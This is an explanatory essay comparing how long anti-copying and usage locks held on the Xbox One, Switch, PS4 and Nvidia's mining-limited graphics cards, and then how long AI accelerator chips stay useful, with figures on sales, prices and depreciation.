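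When the console starts, a small security processor inside the main chip runs first. It starts with the boot ROM, which is code built permanently into the silicon. This code checks the next program before running it, that program checks the one after, and so on up to the games. Each stage can use only the keys it needs and loses access to them afterwards. As on the Xbox 360, fuses prevent a return to older software. Once the console is running, a hypervisor keeps games and apps in separate operating systems, so a flaw in an app doesn't give access to games.

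Microsoft also planned for some of these protections to fail. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a conference abstract, describes nearly every layer as disposable, because breaking one version doesn't let an attacker decrypt or run later updates and games. The designers of Blu-ray's protection had the same aim, but Microsoft could send a new version to every console over the internet and require it for online play. The boot ROM was the only exception, because no update can change it.

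Attackers made some progress. ConsoleMods' *Xbox One:Scene History* lists a 2017 method for editing saved games, which Microsoft had fixed before it became public. In July 2024, two researchers released Collateral Damage, which gave owners control of the part of the system that runs apps. De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* explains that the exploit did not allow piracy, and Microsoft soon patched it. That same month, however, hobbyists released a tool that copied games off consoles with older system versions, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

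This was a partial bypass. A commenter on the forum Hacker News says people used it to run *Minecraft: Xbox One Edition* on a PC, but it did not let Xbox owners play copied discs. A programmer who helped with Collateral Damage wrote in the same discussion that it was not really a proper hack of the console.

### The break of March 2026

Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, presented the full break at the RE//verse conference in March 2026. He disturbed the processor's power supply during startup, which made the boot ROM run his own code. Everything else on the console depends on the boot ROM, so the attack gave control of every later layer and made it possible to decrypt the games.

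Microsoft cannot patch this, because the boot ROM code is fixed in the silicon. The programmer Mike Hearn, summarizing the talk on Hacker News, says that the boot ROM contains no bugs and that the attack works by making the hardware malfunction.

The attack works only on the original 2013 model, not on the Xbox One S or Xbox One X. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a set of Microsoft slides, lists protection against this kind of attack as a feature of the One X, so the company had strengthened later chips years before anyone publicly broke the first one. The attack is also impractical for ordinary owners. Pure Xbox describes it as very difficult and requiring several hardware modifications. TechSpot mentions speculation that someone could build a chip that automates it, but in March the attack was a laboratory demonstration.

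Even if such a chip had gone on sale the next day, Microsoft would have lost little. The One S replaced the 2013 model in 2016, almost ten years before the break. The Xbox Series X and S replaced the Xbox One in November 2020, and Microsoft had stopped making all versions of the older console by the end of that year. Publishers still release some games for the Xbox One, so its game sales are not quite zero, but its protected share must be very close to 100 percent.

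A break that came too late to affect the Xbox One's sales could still help people attack newer products that share its design. Microsoft (2020), for example, announced Pluton, a security processor for Windows PCs that used technology pioneered in the Xbox. The risk in this case seems modest, because the attack relied on the first chips lacking protections that later chips have.

### Was anybody trying?

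Many people think the Xbox One lasted so long because it wasn't worth attacking. *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026), a blog post, argues that Microsoft's best defence was making a console that nobody cared enough about to spend months hacking. Almost all of the console's games also came out on PC, where they were easier to pirate, and hobbyists who wanted to run their own programs could pay $19 for Microsoft's developer mode instead of hacking the console.

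Others on Hacker News disagreed. One commenter wrote that the people who had broken the Xbox 360 badly wanted to attack its successor and "were just outgunned". Another said that graduate students in security had been studying the Xbox One since its release. The dates are better evidence than these anonymous claims. Microsoft didn't open developer mode or begin routinely releasing its own new games on PC until 2016. Until then the Xbox One had exclusive games such as *Halo 5* and no official way to run homebrew, yet it went more than two years without being broken, compared with twelve months at most for the Xbox 360.

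The difficulty of the eventual attack is also evidence of good engineering. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes automated campaigns of up to millions of restarts, and custom equipment to work out what the chip was doing. But this shows only that one route was hard. If more people had looked, somebody might have found an easier one.

Both explanations are probably right for different years. Good engineering explains why the lock survived until 2016, and a lack of interest may well have helped it last for years after that. The exact number hardly matters to Microsoft, which no longer needed the lock after about 2020.

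Developer mode was arguably part of the defence. One commenter recalled a Microsoft developer explaining that the company had introduced it partly to separate hobbyists from pirates, so that they would have no reason to work together. In a set of university slides, *Requirements Framework for Video Game Console Security*, Tsang likewise suggests it as a compromise that could delay attacks. Sony had a similar outlet in OtherOS but removed it. Microsoft kept developer mode but made it inconvenient, for example by limiting the memory that programs could use.

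The PC versions of Xbox One games gave pirates less reason to attack the console, but they also made its lock less valuable to Microsoft. Someone determined not to pay for a game could often get a free copy on a PC, however secure the console was. The lock may therefore have saved only a small fraction of sales even with a protected share near 100 percent, as with films that pirates could copy from DVD while the Blu-ray disc was still locked.

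### The Switch's first fourteen months

The Switch used an Nvidia processor whose boot ROM contained a bug. Kate Temkin and a group called ReSwitched published it in April 2018. Prado, in *Breaking the console*, explains that the bug let owners run their own code before the console had checked any signatures, and that Nintendo could not patch it on consoles it had already sold. The method needed no soldering and almost no equipment, so ordinary owners could soon use it. Trent (2019), in *The Power of Physical Access*, called the capabilities that Switch modders had developed in under two years "devastating".

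Nintendo had sold about 18 million Switches by the time of the break. Its lifetime sales eventually reached more than 155 million consoles and well over a billion games. Only about 5 percent of those games were sold before the break, roughly the same share as for the Wii.

However, Nintendo could restore the lock on new Switches. Consoles with a corrected chip began to reach shops in mid-2018, and a revised processor followed in 2019. Nintendo had sold about 20 million consoles by mid-2018, so at most around 13 percent of all Switches, plus any older stock still in shops, can have had the original flaw. Owners of the rest needed a different method, and the ones that later appeared involved fitting a chip inside the console.

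This protected Nintendo against people who wanted to play copied games on their own Switch, but it did much less to prevent the copying itself. New games also had to run on the older hardware, so anyone with one of the 20 million vulnerable consoles could decrypt a new game and put it online. Other people could then play it on a PC with an emulator, a program that imitates the console. Nintendo sued the makers of one emulator, Yuzu, in February 2024, alleging that people had downloaded *The Legend of Zelda: Tears of the Kingdom* more than a million times before its official release. The developers settled within days for $2.4 million and stopped distributing the program.

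### Bans and prosecutions

From 2018 Nintendo also banned consoles from its online service when it caught them running copied games. A banned Switch can still play copied games but can't play online or buy downloads, so someone who wants both copied games and the online service needs a second console. At $300, a second console costs as much as five games. That is half of Chen's target for the Xbox One, even though the Switch's lock cost almost nothing to defeat. Bans deter only people who care about online play, and they don't stop anyone from playing copies on a PC.

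In October 2020 the US Department of Justice announced charges against three alleged leaders of Team Xecuter, a group that sold devices for playing copied games on the Switch and other consoles. Its products included chips for the revised Switch. One of the three, Gary Bowser, pleaded guilty the next year, and a court sentenced him to 40 months in prison in February 2022. He agreed to pay Nintendo a total of $14.5 million across the criminal case and a civil suit.

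The arrests removed the best-known supplier of these devices, but other sellers soon offered clones of its chips. The free software for the original, flawed consoles didn't depend on Team Xecuter. Prosecution probably helped most by keeping the devices out of ordinary shops and making them harder to find, as the law had done for DVD copiers.

US prosecutors put the group's cost to game companies at more than $65 million, or about 1.1 million copies at $60 a game. Switch owners bought nearly 590 million games up to March 2021, so even if all the losses had been on the Switch, they would have come to about 0.2 percent of sales. If the break had displaced 20 percent of sales from April 2018 on, as early cracks of Denuvo games seem to, the loss would have been about 130 million games by March 2021. The prosecutors' figure covers only one group and may be conservative, but a displacement rate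 near 20 percent still seems unlikely unless other forms of piracy displaced a hundred times as many sales as this group did.

Game sales per console don't suggest a disaster either. In the year to March 2022, Nintendo sold 2.4 games for each Switch that customers had bought. At the same age, the figure was 1.1 for the Wii and 2.7 for the PS3. The pandemic probably raised the Switch's figure, and many Wii owners had lost interest by that stage, so this comparison doesn't show how many game sales piracy displaced. Even so, the figures make it hard to argue that an early, permanent break ruins a console's game sales.

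### Old firmware on the PlayStation 4

Chen's claim that the PS4 had gone uncracked overstated the console's security. By early 2018, more than a year before the talk, some owners were playing copied games, but only on consoles that still had firmware (system software) from 2016.

That limit reduces the damage considerably. PS4 attacks used software flaws, as Prado explains, and Sony could fix them with updates. Sometimes Sony fixed a flaw before attackers found it. FB-Sec, in *PS4 9.00 Kernel Exploit*, says that attackers found the flaw in version 9.00 by comparing it with the later version 9.03. By then, anyone who had let the console update itself could no longer use the flaw.

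An owner who stays on old firmware can't play online through the PlayStation Network, and new games generally require newer firmware. Pirates could alter some of these games to run on older firmware, but only after someone had decrypted each one. New consoles also leave the factory with current firmware. So a break that works only on old firmware doesn't cut the protected share to zero for every later game, as an unfixable break can.

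A smaller d accounts for this in the loss formula. Suppose 3 percent of owners keep their PS4 on firmware with a known flaw, and that they would otherwise buy as many games as anyone else. Even if all of them stopped buying games, Sony would lose only 3 percent of later sales. The 3 percent is invented, but the share of owners on vulnerable firmware limits the loss whatever the true figure. That share rises when a new attack covers recent firmware, then shrinks as people update or replace their consoles.

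The PS4's lock failed repeatedly against owners who kept their consoles offline and waited, but it mostly held against people who wanted to play new games online with their friends. It would therefore be misleading to say either that the lock lasted four years or that it was never broken.

The table extends the earlier one to these three consoles. Microsoft stopped reporting Xbox console sales in 2015, so the Xbox One total is an outside estimate. The PlayStation 4 and Switch totals come from Sony's and Nintendo's published figures.

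| Break | Date | Consoles sold by then | Share of lifetime consoles | Share of lifetime games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox One, some games copied off consoles with older software | July 2024 | About 58 million | 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Xbox One, full control of the 2013 model | March 2026 | About 58 million | 100% | Nearly 100% |
| PS4, copied games on old firmware only | Early 2018 | About 74 million | 63% | – |
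| Switch, unpatchable flaw in early units | April 2018 | About 18 million | 12% | About 5% |

Of the three consoles, the Xbox One had the longest-lasting lock and sold the fewest units, while the Switch had the weakest lock and sold the most. As with the Wii, this doesn't show much about how the lock affected sales.

The Xbox One met Chen's published financial target for as long as Microsoft was selling the console. Outsiders have also been quick to call its lock a triumph. One Hacker News commenter wrote that the lock was a success once it had given Microsoft a year, and an unqualified triumph once it had lasted the generation. That standard is reasonable, but people proposed it after the lock was broken.

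### The current consoles

The PlayStation 5 and the Xbox Series consoles both went on sale in November 2020. Researchers have published several ways to bypass the PS5's security, including one called Byepervisor that works only on firmware from the console's first months. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles, Xbox Says the One to Mod* (Barr, 2026) reports that owners were modifying their PS5s by October 2026. For most of the PS5's life, at least, whether a console could be broken into has depended on its firmware, as with the PS4.

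The lock on the Xbox Series consoles has held better. Collateral Damage worked on both them and the Xbox One in 2024, but it reached only the apps, and no full break appears to be public as of December 2026. *Xbox Series X* (Z0RN, 2026) cites a Fortune report that Microsoft plans to release their successor in 2028. If so, the lock has already held for six of the eight years it needs to.

Nintendo's Switch 2 went on sale in June 2025. In March 2026, a commenter on Hacker News predicted that it would not be cracked before 2035, citing Nvidia's heavily revised security and Nintendo's small, carefully written operating system. Z0RN (2026) reports in *Nintendo Switch 2* that seven months later a security researcher demonstrated the first software jailbreak and used it to put new characters into *Mario Kart World*. The console was sixteen months old, a little older than the Switch had been in April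 2018. But the demonstration doesn't yet let ordinary owners play copied games, and Nintendo can usually fix a software flaw with an update, which it could not do for the flaw in the Switch's boot ROM.

Older consoles may be a poor guide to how long these locks will last. Barr attributes much of the recent increase in console modding to amateurs using AI tools. The locks on PC games and Blu-ray discs held partly because few people were trying to break them. If AI tools let far more people do this work, someone could break a lock as strong as the Xbox One's while its maker is still selling the console.

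## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The locks on games, discs and consoles were meant to prevent copying. In February 2021, the chip designer Nvidia restricted its graphics cards because miners were buying cards it wanted gamers to have. Graphics cards are good at mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network then paid people to run vast numbers of repetitive calculations. Ethereum's price rose sharply during a worldwide chip shortage, and miners could outbid gamers for the few cards in the shops. Nvidia's limiter, later labelled Lite Hash Rate, detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed (the hash rate) by about half without slowing games.

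### An aim without a period

A week before the first limited card went on sale, Matt Wuebbling of Nvidia described the limiter in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021) as a step to "help ensure GeForce GPUs end up in the hands of gamers". GeForce is Nvidia's brand for gaming cards. Three months later, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, he wrote that Nvidia also hoped for "better prices". Neither announcement specified a period, a price or a number of cards, so Nvidia was even vaguer than Denuvo had been with its "first weeks".

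Nvidia also had commercial reasons. Along with the limiter, it launched the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), a card for miners that had no display outputs. According to an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator, during the 2017 boom Nvidia's senior managers had already wanted to capture miners' demand while protecting gamers' supply. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, pointed out another benefit. When mining stops being profitable, miners sell their cards second-hand, and in 2018 those cards had competed with Nvidia's new ones.

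All these aims required the limiter to hold for as long as mining was profitable enough to make people buy cards. Nvidia could not control how long that would be.

### How the limiter came apart

The RTX 3060, the first card with the limiter, went on sale on 25 February 2021. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*, an Nvidia spokesman had promised that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit. Less than three weeks after the launch, Nvidia accidentally removed most of the limit by giving developers and Windows testers a driver without the complete limiter code. The card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it.

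The company withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating and did not expire. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, noted that the release could have done more damage, because the driver did not run on Linux, which industrial miners preferred, and some of the other checks still worked. Nvidia restored the limit in later drivers, and in mid-May it began shipping a revised RTX 3060 that did not work with older ones. Owners of the original card could still use the unrestricted driver to mine at full speed.

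In late May, Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. These models had been on sale without it since the previous autumn, and the cards already sold kept their full mining speed. The top model, the RTX 3090, never got a limiter because its $1,500 price made it less attractive to miners.

The limit on the revised cards held for less than three months. On 15 August 2021, an update to the mining program NBMiner raised their mining speed from 50 percent of normal to between 68 and 70 percent, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). The bypass was partial, but it was practical for mass use because miners only had to update their software. Another program, T-Rex, later used the cards' idle capacity to mine a second cryptocurrency.

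Nobody got much further for almost nine months, though someone circulated a fake unlocker that contained malware. On 7 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced a full bypass, in a post that The Cryptonomist (2022) reproduces. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* tested it on an RTX 3080 Ti, whose mining speed rose from 77 million hashes per second to about 109 million. Two cards released in 2022 had a newer version of the limiter, which held until 19 May, when NiceHash recovered 90 percent of their speed.

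On 15 September 2022, Ethereum changed to a system that needs no mining, an event known as the Merge. The next month, Nvidia released a driver without the limiter. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reports that the release notes did not mention the change.

### Half of the intended effect

The protected share is defined for a lock that is either working or broken, but Nvidia's limiter failed in steps. A better measure is the time-weighted average share of mining speed that the limiter withheld. The table covers the cards that Nvidia revised in May 2021, with an assumed sale date of 25 May.

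| Period | Days | Mining speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May to 15 August 2021 | 82 | 50% |
| 15 August 2021 to 7 May 2022 | 265 | 30% |
| 7 May to 15 September 2022 | 131 | 0% |

average = (82 × 50 + 265 × 30 + 131 × 0) / 478 = 25 percent

An unbroken limiter would have withheld 50 percent throughout, so this one had about half its intended effect. Picking a single date for the break gives very different results. The limiter lasted for 17 percent of the period if NBMiner's update counts as the break, and for 73 percent if only the full bypass counts.

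The average counts every day equally, although few limited cards existed in the first months, when the limiter was strongest. If Nvidia sold them at a steady rate and miners kept running them, the average loss of speed across all cards in use was only 16 percent, a third of the intended effect. Miners could also recover some of the lost income by mining a second currency at the same time. In the extreme case where the second currency made up all the lost income from August 2021 on, the limiter cost miners an average of 9 percent of their income.

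Many miners also used cards without a limiter. Nvidia's rival AMD did not restrict its cards, and on 15 November 2021 AMD cards made up 45 percent of those running HiveOS, a program for monitoring mining machines, according to *Ethereum Emissions* (2021). Even if every Nvidia card had been limited and all cards were equally fast, the limiter would have withheld only about 17 percent of their combined speed at that point.

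### What miners would pay

Halving a card's mining speed reduces what it earns but does not prevent mining. According to figures in Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023), a card as fast as the RTX 3060 Ti earned nearly $15 a day in early May 2021, and a miner could recover even the inflated eBay price of a card in about 100 days. At half speed that would take at least 200 days, which was still attractive to anyone who expected to mine for more than a year. But miners would pay less for a slower card, so gamers had a better chance of outbidding them.

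Prices moved in that direction. Without a limiter, the RTX 3060 Ti and the RTX 3070 mine at almost the same speed (60 and 62 million hashes per second, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*). In June 2021 they also sold for almost the same price on eBay. By August, most RTX 3060 Ti cards on offer had the limiter, while many RTX 3070 cards still did not, and the RTX 3060 Ti was 22 percent cheaper. The 2021 prices in this table come from TechSpot (2021), and the 2022 prices, which include used cards, come from Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge*.

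| Card | List price | June 2021 | August 2021 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | $400 | $1,255 | $952 | $424 |
| RTX 3070 | $500 | $1,261 | $1,228 | $463 |
| RTX 3080 | $700 | $1,948 | $1,643 | $665 |
| RTX 3090 (never limited) | $1,500 | $2,962 | $2,607 | $957 |
| AMD RX 6700 XT (never limited) | $480 | $907 | $793 | $378 |

The gap was even wider within a single model. TechSpot found in August that most RTX 3060 Ti cards with the limiter sold for around $850, while those without it cost at least $1,250. The two versions ran games equally well, so buyers paid the extra $400 only for faster mining. Gamers who chose the limited version clearly benefited, but probably by less than $400, because miners pushed up the price of the unlimited version as they competed for the dwindling stock left after Nvidia stopped making it.

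These prices also suggest that miners were still buying cards. With NBMiner's update, the limited card mined at about 42 million hashes per second, so buyers were paying about $20 for each million hashes per second, compared with about $21 for the unlimited version. If gamers had been setting the price of the limited card, there would be no particular reason for the two figures to be so close. More likely, miners were buying both versions and paying for each according to what it could earn. A limited card still cost more than twice its list price.

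### Who bought the cards

There is little direct evidence on miners' purchases. TechPowerUp reported an estimate that miners and scalpers (people who buy scarce goods to resell them) bought about 700,000 of the newest graphics cards in the first quarter of 2021, roughly a quarter of those distributed. There seems to be no comparable figure for the months after the revised cards arrived.

In August 2021, Nvidia told investors that the contribution of mining to its gaming revenue was "difficult to quantify" (NVIDIA's *Earnings Call Transcript*). It also reported that more than 80 percent of the current-generation GeForce cards it shipped in the previous quarter had the limiter. This figure does not show who bought the cards. TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* took it as a sign that most had gone to gamers, but the eBay prices from August suggest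 that miners bought limited cards too.

Sales of the CMP are a slightly better test. If the limiter had made gaming cards useless for mining, miners should have turned to the cards Nvidia made for them. Nvidia sold $266 million of CMPs in the quarter to 1 August 2021, after forecasting $400 million. Sales fell to $105 million and then $24 million in the next two quarters, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*. The total for the fiscal year was $550 million, compared with $12.5 billion for gaming products.

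CMP sales fell to $105 million in the quarter of NBMiner's bypass, but the bypass can't be the whole reason, since sales were already well below the forecast. The CMP was not a good product for miners. One of the smaller models ran at 36 million hashes per second, slower than an RTX 3060 Ti with the limiter partly bypassed, and CMPs had little resale value to gamers because they could not drive a screen. Some large buyers may have preferred them anyway. The mining company Hut 8 spent $30 million on new graphics processors in 2021, though *Ethereum Emissions* does not separate CMPs from gaming cards in that figure.

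### Falling coin prices and recovering supply

The revised cards arrived just as Ethereum's price was crashing, which makes the limiter's effect hard to isolate. Ethereum had lost almost 20 percent of its value in the week before Nvidia's announcement on 18 May. Wccftech (2021) attributed the fall in card prices that summer to the crash and to increased production, without crediting the limiter.

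AMD's cards, which had no mining limit, offer a rough comparison. In Germany, Nvidia's current cards peaked at 304 percent of list price in May 2021 and AMD's at 214 percent, according to 3DCenter figures reported by TechPowerUp (2021). By the start of July, both were at 153 percent (Thubron, *Graphics card prices are no longer falling rapidly*). Nvidia's prices had fallen by 50 percent and AMD's by 29 percent. If the limiter caused the entire difference between these declines, it made Nvidia's cards about 30 percent cheaper than they would otherwise have been.

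That figure is almost certainly too high. Nvidia's cards had risen further above list price than AMD's, probably because miners wanted them more, so a crash in Ethereum would have hit them harder with or without a limiter. Prices on eBay support this. In the weeks after 16 May, the RTX 3090, which had no limiter, lost 32 percent of its price, while the RTX 3080 and 3070 lost 25 percent. In a later eBay survey by Tom's Hardware, however, the three newly limited models fell by around 10 percent and the RTX 3090 fell by less. Limited cards were reaching buyers by then, so the limiter could have caused the difference, but Nvidia had also just launched two more models, which added to the supply.

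If the limiter was holding down the price of Nvidia's cards, NBMiner's bypass, which undid two fifths of it, should have raised that price relative to AMD's. But German prices for both brands rose by nearly the same proportion between their summer low and mid-September, from 150 to 170 percent of list price for Nvidia and from 153 to 174 percent for AMD. TechPowerUp linked both increases to supply.

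Prices fell most when the limiter was weakest. Between August 2021 and August 2022, every card in the eBay table lost more than half of its price. The RTX 3090 lost the most, 63 percent, and AMD's RX 6700 XT lost 52 percent. The limiter can't explain this, since neither of those cards had it and NiceHash had fully bypassed it on most of the others by May 2022. Lower mining profits and better supply helped gamers far more than Nvidia's restriction did. The limiter itself probably took well under a quarter off the price of some models for a few months in mid-2021.

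### A window that Ethereum closed

By the time NiceHash released its full bypass, hardly anyone had a reason to buy a card for mining. An RTX 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day at full speed and would have taken nearly a year to earn back its price, while Ethereum's developers expected to end mining within months. Some cards were already selling at or below list price. The bypass helped miners who already owned limited cards, but it did not bring the shortage back. If the limiter only had to hold until the shortage ended, around the date of the full bypass, it withheld an average of 35 percent of mining speed over that period, or 69 percent of its intended effect.

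The Merge then removed any purpose the limiter still had. An estimated 20 million graphics cards had been mining Ethereum, and soon after the Merge most cards were earning less than 50 cents a day from mining. The cards would still run games for years, and Nvidia was still selling them. A console maker can estimate from earlier generations how long its lock has to last, but how long Nvidia's limiter had to last depended on when Ethereum's developers would finish the Merge.

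The planned date of the Merge kept slipping. In August 2021, TechSpot (2021) expected the switch later that year or early in 2022. By spring 2022 the plan was June, and then a few months after June. With the same limiter, broken on the same dates, a Merge on 1 January 2022 would have raised the average withheld to 37 percent, three quarters of the intended effect. If the Merge had slipped another year, to September 2023, the average would have been 14 percent.

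Nvidia could not have known in February 2021 how long its limiter would have to hold, but it could have set a condition, for example that the limiter had to hold until cards were back at list price. Outsiders could then have checked whether it did. Instead, Nvidia kept the limiter until October 2022, when it had a large stock of old cards to sell and a new generation was arriving. Digital Trends asked whether Nvidia dropped the limit because mining no longer mattered or because it wanted to clear that stock, but in either case it no longer had a reason to turn miners away.

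## How long an AI chip stays useful

Nvidia's mining limiter had to last only until Ethereum stopped paying miners, and the cards stayed useful for years after that. An AI accelerator, a chip built to train or run AI models, could also outlast the reason for restricting it. "Useful life" can mean four things, which people often confuse. Accounting life is the period over which the owner spreads the chip's cost in its accounts. Physical life lasts until the chip fails. Economic life lasts until the chip earns less than it costs to run. Frontier life is the period in which leading AI companies train their best models on that generation of chip.

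Most of the evidence comes from Nvidia's data-center GPUs. The A100 went on sale in 2020 and the H100 in 2022. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, and both belong to the Hopper generation. Blackwell chips such as the B200 followed in late 2024.

### Six years on the books

A company that pays $40,000 for a chip and expects to use it for four years records an expense of $10,000 a year. If it expects eight years, the expense falls to $5,000 and its reported profit rises, although nothing about the chip has changed. The example comes from the accounting professor Shivaram Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*

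Between 2020 and 2024, large technology companies steadily lengthened the lives they assumed for their servers, according to the National Law Review. Alphabet and CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, both moved to six years in 2023. Amazon had also reached six, but in 2025 it cut the figure to five for some of its equipment, citing the faster pace of AI development. Meta raised its figure that year from five years to five and a half. Microsoft's disclosed range of two to six years, reported in Wallstreetcn's *Is the trillion-dollar AI investment return exaggerated?* (2025), is too wide to reveal much about its GPUs. Six years was still the usual figure in September 2026, when Zeoli (2026) reviewed the evidence in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*

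Managers choose these periods, and a longer one makes their results look better. Lenders have an incentive to choose shorter periods. Borrowers typically repay loans secured on GPUs over three to five years, but the chips may stay useful for longer, since a cautious lender would want its money back before they became worthless.

### Few chips wear out

A widely quoted failure rate of 9 percent a year comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, faulty GPUs interrupted training 148 times and faults in their memory interrupted it another 72 times. That is 220 interruptions in about 2,400 chip-years. But Zeoli points out that most memory errors need only a software repair and a restart, so most of these interruptions did not mean a dead chip.

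Replacements are a better measure of how long chips last. The Delta cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, in Illinois, replaced about 0.36 percent of its A100s and 0.82 percent of its H100s a year. The H100 figure rests on only two replacements among 608 chips in 146 days, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent. Even at 3 percent, 83 percent of the chips would still work after six years, compared with 57 percent at the misread rate of 9 percent.

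Cloud companies have kept older chips for more than six years. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100, the A100's predecessor, in September 2025 after eight years, and Google Cloud shut down its last P100s, an even older model, a year later. According to Zeoli, neither company retired the chips because they had stopped working. Google's head of AI infrastructure said in 2025 that Google's own chips were still in full use after seven or eight years, and Neural Foundry reports that Google was turning customers away.

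An AI chip can therefore probably run for at least eight years, but its maker may stop supporting it sooner. In August 2025, Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from new versions of CUDA, the software programmers use to run work on its chips. A restriction that depends on regular updates could stop receiving them while the chips are still running.

### What a chip earns

An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. By early 2025, the price on the spot market, where customers rent without a long commitment, had fallen to $3.60. The hourly rate on one-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. In mid-September the spot price was $2.75.

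Those are market averages, and list prices can be much higher. In October 2026, Amazon's cloud business charged $6.88 an hour for an H100 on demand, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices*. Newer chips cost more to rent, and their prices have been less stable. Tunguz (2026) put the B200 at $4.95 an hour in late April, up from $2.31 in early March.

The A100 has the longest record. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for it in 2020, and six years later it rented for between $1.02 and $1.58, a decline of about 18 percent a year. Zeoli estimates that it costs about 40 cents an hour to run, of which 5 cents is for electricity and most of the rest is for data center space. So the A100 still rents for roughly three times what it costs to run.

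If its rent kept falling by 18 percent a year from $1.30, the A100 would stop covering its running costs after another six years, at the age of about twelve. Its earnings would cover electricity alone until rents had fallen by at least another 95 percent. An owner might remove it long before then, because a newer chip could earn more from the same power and space. But, as Rajgopal notes, new chips may need different buildings, more power and better cooling.

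Zeoli also worked out what a single H100 earned. It cost $40,000 in the second half of 2023, including its share of the server, network and storage, and its owner rented it out 70 percent of the time at spot prices. The figures for the last three years assume a rent of $2.35.

| Year of use | Income after running costs | Share of six-year income earned by year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | 32% |
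| 2 | $17,800 | 50% |
| 3 | $14,700 | 64% |
| 4 | $12,000 | 76% |
| 5 | $12,000 | 88% |
| 6 | $12,000 | 100% |

The owner recovered the price of the chip in about a year and a half. Later buyers may not recover it as quickly, because the first year's income depended on the 2023 shortage. The early years' share of the chip's total income would also be lower if the chip kept producing income after its sixth year.

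This curve is much flatter than a PC game's and closer to that of the Wii, which took about three years to reach half its lifetime game sales.

### Three years or six

In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, said the big cloud companies were exaggerating their profits by depreciating AI hardware too slowly. He thought the hardware was worth using for only two to three years, and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Depreciating a $40,000 chip over three years creates an annual expense of $13,333, twice as much as depreciating it over six.

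A critic named Jarc, quoted in Fortune (2025), estimated that AI chips stay useful for only one to two years. Jarc argued that Nvidia was now releasing new chips every year and that investors' money was keeping demand for old ones artificially high.

Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciated the chips over four to six years because the chips had proved useful for that long. CoreWeave had some evidence for this, because it had just renewed a contract for H100s at a price within 5 percent of the old one, according to Webull's *How Fast Does an AI Chip Depreciate*.

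Prices in 2026 mostly contradicted Burry's estimate. The first H100s were three years old in late 2025, so by his reckoning they should have been nearly worthless. Instead, the rent for H100s on one-year contracts rose by 38 percent in the five months to March. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the increase to a surge in demand for Anthropic's Claude models and open models, and to newly funded AI companies looking for GPUs. In August, CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029, when the design will be nine years old.

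This settles the question for the A100 and very nearly for the H100, but it is weaker evidence about chips bought in 2026. Owners of old chips benefited from a shortage, and they may do badly if supply catches up, since customers with a choice will usually prefer newer hardware. Age affected prices even during the shortage. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) tracks the median posted price for three groups of GPUs. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour for the newest group and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest. Some of this reflects changes in which models and providers were on the list.

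Jarc's point about subsidies is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so customers were clearly paying large sums for AI, but they may not have been paying its full cost.

Resale prices would test the accounts more directly than rents, but few used AI chips are traded. The V100 once cost around $10,000 and sold for a few hundred dollars by late 2025, according to Neural Foundry, a fall of more than 95 percent. Yet cloud companies had rented out V100s for eight years, so a chip can have a long useful life and be a good purchase even if it loses nearly all its resale value.

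Burry may also have been right about profits for a different reason. Companies charge the same depreciation every year, but a chip earns the most in its first years, so a young fleet looks more profitable than it will later. Zeoli calculates that if the number of chips grows by 50 percent a year, depreciation takes up 31 percent of the fleet's cash income, compared with about 40 percent under a method that charges more in the early years. Cooper (2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*) likewise doubts that the assumed lives are unreasonable but thinks the accounting rules can still make depreciation misleading.

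The argument continued a year later, in November 2026, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that better software could keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal answered that the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the accounts are right or that the spending pays off.

### Two or three years at the frontier

Frontier life is the hardest of the four to measure, because AI companies often don't say which chips they trained a model on. Nvidia's sales give a rough estimate. It sold its first H100s in the third quarter of 2022, and Blackwell chips made up most of its sales by mid-2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the H100 accounted for less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026.

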